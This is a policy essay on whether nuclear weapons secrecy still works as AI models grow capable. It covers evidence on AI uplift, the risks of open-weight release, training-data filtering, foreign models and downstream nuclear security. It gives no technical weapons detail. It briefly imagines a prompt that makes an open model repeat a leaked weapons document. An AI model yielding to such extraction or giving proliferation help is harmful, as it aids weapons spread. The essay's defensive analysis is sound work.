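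AI companies have an interest in finding that the main danger lies outside their models. The forum's findings also came from workshops on theft and sabotage at civilian sites. The workshops excluded weapon design because discussing it would have required classified information, so the findings are better evidence about protecting material than about the value of design secrets. The National Security Archive has no such interest, and it is appealing some of DOE's redactions to the experiment's records. It also calls access to material the most significant barrier, but it accepts that design information deserves special protection.

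Restricted Data includes information about producing special nuclear material as well as designing weapons, so the contrast between material and information doesn't fit it well. Secrecy about enrichment helps make the material hard to obtain. If an AI model helped a country build a smaller or less detectable enrichment plant, inspectors would lose some of the advantage that the argument depends on. The case for relaxing secrecy is therefore much stronger for weapon design than for enrichment.

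### What secrecy about design still adds

Even when secrecy doesn't prevent a country from building a bomb, it can make the weapons program slower and more expensive, and leave the government unsure whether the weapon will work.

The uncertainty that secrecy creates may be its most valuable effect, because a government that does not trust its design may decide to test it, and a test is hard to hide from the international network of sensors that detects nuclear explosions. Dobson and Selden believed their own design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Judging by Eby and Germain's comments, Dobson and Selden were probably too confident even about their own, simpler weapon.

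A weapons program also needs tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues and can't easily write down. Frank accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but thought real understanding was much harder to pass on. The need for tacit knowledge slows the spread of weapons, but mostly not because of secrecy law, since an experienced engineer's judgment is hard to copy whether or not DOE classifies it.

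A capable AI tutor could make this work easier. Selden described looking up one subject after another in the library and stumbling across useful publications. An AI agent can do such a search in minutes, check the calculations and explain why something went wrong. Allison and Herzog warn that models trained on scientific papers and technical manuals might guide less experienced people through work that once required specialists.

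Most of this help would be ordinary teaching in physics, chemistry and engineering, which DOE presumes to be unclassified, so secrecy law would not cover it as RD. The remaining secrets become more valuable as AI lowers the other obstacles.

The secrets most worth keeping are probably the results of real nuclear tests, which an agent working from public sources would still lack.

### Evidence on how much AI helps

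No government or company is known to have published a study measuring how much a current AI model helps people design or build a nuclear weapon. The public evidence is mostly expert judgment and comparisons with biology.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses the risks from general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 independent experts. Its section on weapons covers only biological and chemical ones, but the absence of nuclear weapons does not mean that the experts found the nuclear risk to be low.

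Its evidence on biology is still relevant to tacit knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virology experts it was compared with at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, a skill people normally learn at the bench. Early studies of whether AI helps people complete realistic tasks found little or no effect, but a more recent one found substantial help from models without safeguards. The experts remain unsure how far material barriers still hold people back. Their evidence stops in December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

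How much of this applies to nuclear weapons is unclear. The o3 result suggests that AI can teach more practical skill than many people expected, but a country trying to make plutonium has to build and run an industrial plant, which is very different from fixing a laboratory procedure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says there is so little research because people who study how AI helps with weapons, or publish the results, may accidentally break national security law. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, and some results never become public. Nuclear research is even harder, because the correct answers may be Restricted Data and the results of NNSA's tests of Claude remain unpublished.

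Without such data, Allison and Herzog built a simple model of the contest between countries hiding a weapons program and those trying to find it. They give each side a score and subtract one from the other:

*Relative advantage = ability to hide − ability to detect*

The scenarios start hiding at 20 and detection at 50, a relative advantage of −30 that puts detectors well ahead. The ability to hide then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly later, because companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons. Detection improves in occasional jumps because governments have tended to invest in it after a crisis. The scenarios range from one where progress in the tools for hiding levels off to one where AI removes important constraints on building a weapon.

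Allison and Herzog present this as a way to organize the problem, not a forecast. That reading is right, because the starting scores are illustrative and the results depend heavily on the assumption that one side improves smoothly while the other improves in jumps. In their worst case, AI systems might rival a whole weapon design team within a few years.

Allison and Herzog also discuss a more optimistic argument by another researcher, Montgomery, that countries may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programs, as they often have in the past. They reply that commercial AI is already so common that most countries have people who can use it well. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. Their reply is convincing about using AI but less so about the rest of a nuclear program, because a country with many skilled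 AI users would still have to build the plants.

Herzog, Berke and colleagues argued in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, June 2026) that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability but need weapons experts to judge whether it is dangerous. They want a permanent forum where the two groups can decide which capabilities need limits. In April they had met more than 100 experts at a conference in Asilomar, California, that began a process meant to develop practical safeguards. For weapon design, though, the most knowledgeable experts could not share what they know with most of the companies.

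Herzog and colleagues also warn that AI "may eventually" help countries get past bottlenecks in building a bomb. This warning should not count as separate evidence, because the research they refer to appears to be Allison and Herzog's.

The public therefore has little basis for judging whether design secrecy still works, while officials who have seen the test results may know much more. One way to narrow this gap would be to repeat the Nth Country Experiment with a current AI model, on approved computers, and publish the two facts that Frank could disclose in the 1960s. Announcing a success might encourage other countries to try. But most governments probably already suspect that AI can help, and Congress would have evidence to work from instead of guesses.

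### Why open release changes the calculation

If an open-weight model turns out to reveal a secret, nobody can take back every copy. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the file, which may stop casual users, but a determined person can find another copy or use one they have already saved. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

Suppose a developer publishes a model for download in 2026, and in 2028 somebody finds a prompt that makes it repeat a leaked weapons document. Everyone who kept a copy of the model now has the document. To prevent this, officials would have had to find the problem before release, when people had spent the least time studying the model.

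According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If the same gap holds for nuclear knowledge, safeguards on the leading closed models would delay a determined user by perhaps only a year, until an open model could give the same help. That delay would still be useful, especially if inspectors use the time.

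Developers could extend the effect of secrecy by leaving weapons literature out of a model's training data. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as defenses added after training. Filtering also seems to work better for broad subjects than for narrow ones, which supports having DOE recommend leaving out a whole area of literature. Filtering would help less against an agent that can search the web, because the user could tell it to find the missing papers.

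Developers who publish weights often argue that officials should consider only marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This is reasonable for a single release, but many small increases can add up to a large one. The argument is strongest for a particular secret, because once people can reliably get it from one downloadable model, blocking it in the next one achieves almost nothing.

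### Models from other countries

American secrecy law has much less effect on foreign developers than on American ones. A letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026 would not remove any copies of the weights that DeepSeek has published. Chinese companies are now among the most important suppliers of open-weight models, and they can collect the same public web pages as American companies, including any that contain leaked American secrets.

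The government can still protect information that has never left the weapons laboratories and stop an American company from being the first to publish a secret, but it cannot stop a foreign model from working something out from public sources. If strict rules made American models much less useful for ordinary nuclear science, some users would switch to foreign models that they can run on their own computers, where no company monitors for misuse.

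China has nuclear weapons and presumably does not want many more countries to have them, which gives it some basis for cooperation. But progress has been slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Herzog and colleagues report that specific language on AI-related nuclear risks was dropped from the final draft document of the treaty's 2026 review conference.

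### Moving effort downstream

Zhang and Henderson end by questioning whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if an average person can use a model that reconstructs nuclear secrets, "perhaps governance should focus more on downstream interventions". They don't list any, but obvious ones are guarding nuclear material, looking for secret nuclear plants, and controlling sales of specialized equipment. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that it may be better to test and strengthen security at nuclear sites than to concentrate on what AI models can do.

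The main advantage of these measures is that they do not depend on where someone learned about weapons. A country needs the same amount of plutonium whether it gets its design from a Chinese AI model or a library.

Moving downstream would still require secrecy, though. Guards rely partly on attackers not knowing a site's layout, its security systems or when shipments leave, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that AI could piece these details together from public records. In the United States, much of this information would probably be Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information rather than RD. DOE might therefore need to shift some of its attention from what a physicist can work out to what its own sites and contractors publish.

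It would also shift costs to governments and plant operators, who would pay for the extra guards, sensors and inspectors while AI companies earned money from more capable models. After expert meetings held with the forum in 2025, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) concluded that responsibility for reducing the risks would "fall disproportionately on the international nuclear security community".

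Past experience suggests that money for detection might come late. The IAEA got broader inspection powers only after the discovery of Iraq's program, and those powers apply only in countries that agree to them. Allison and Herzog describe the development of detection equipment as underfunded and warn that promising software can sit unused for years because of bureaucratic delays and disputes over sovereignty. AI may also help inspectors, for example by searching satellite images, but countries can disguise the signs it looks for.

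Downstream controls are weakest against a country that already has a large civilian nuclear industry and could divert material from it. The lack of a tested design may be one of its last obstacles, so it could gain the most if the United States gave up design secrecy. But its own physicists could probably design a weapon without American secrets.
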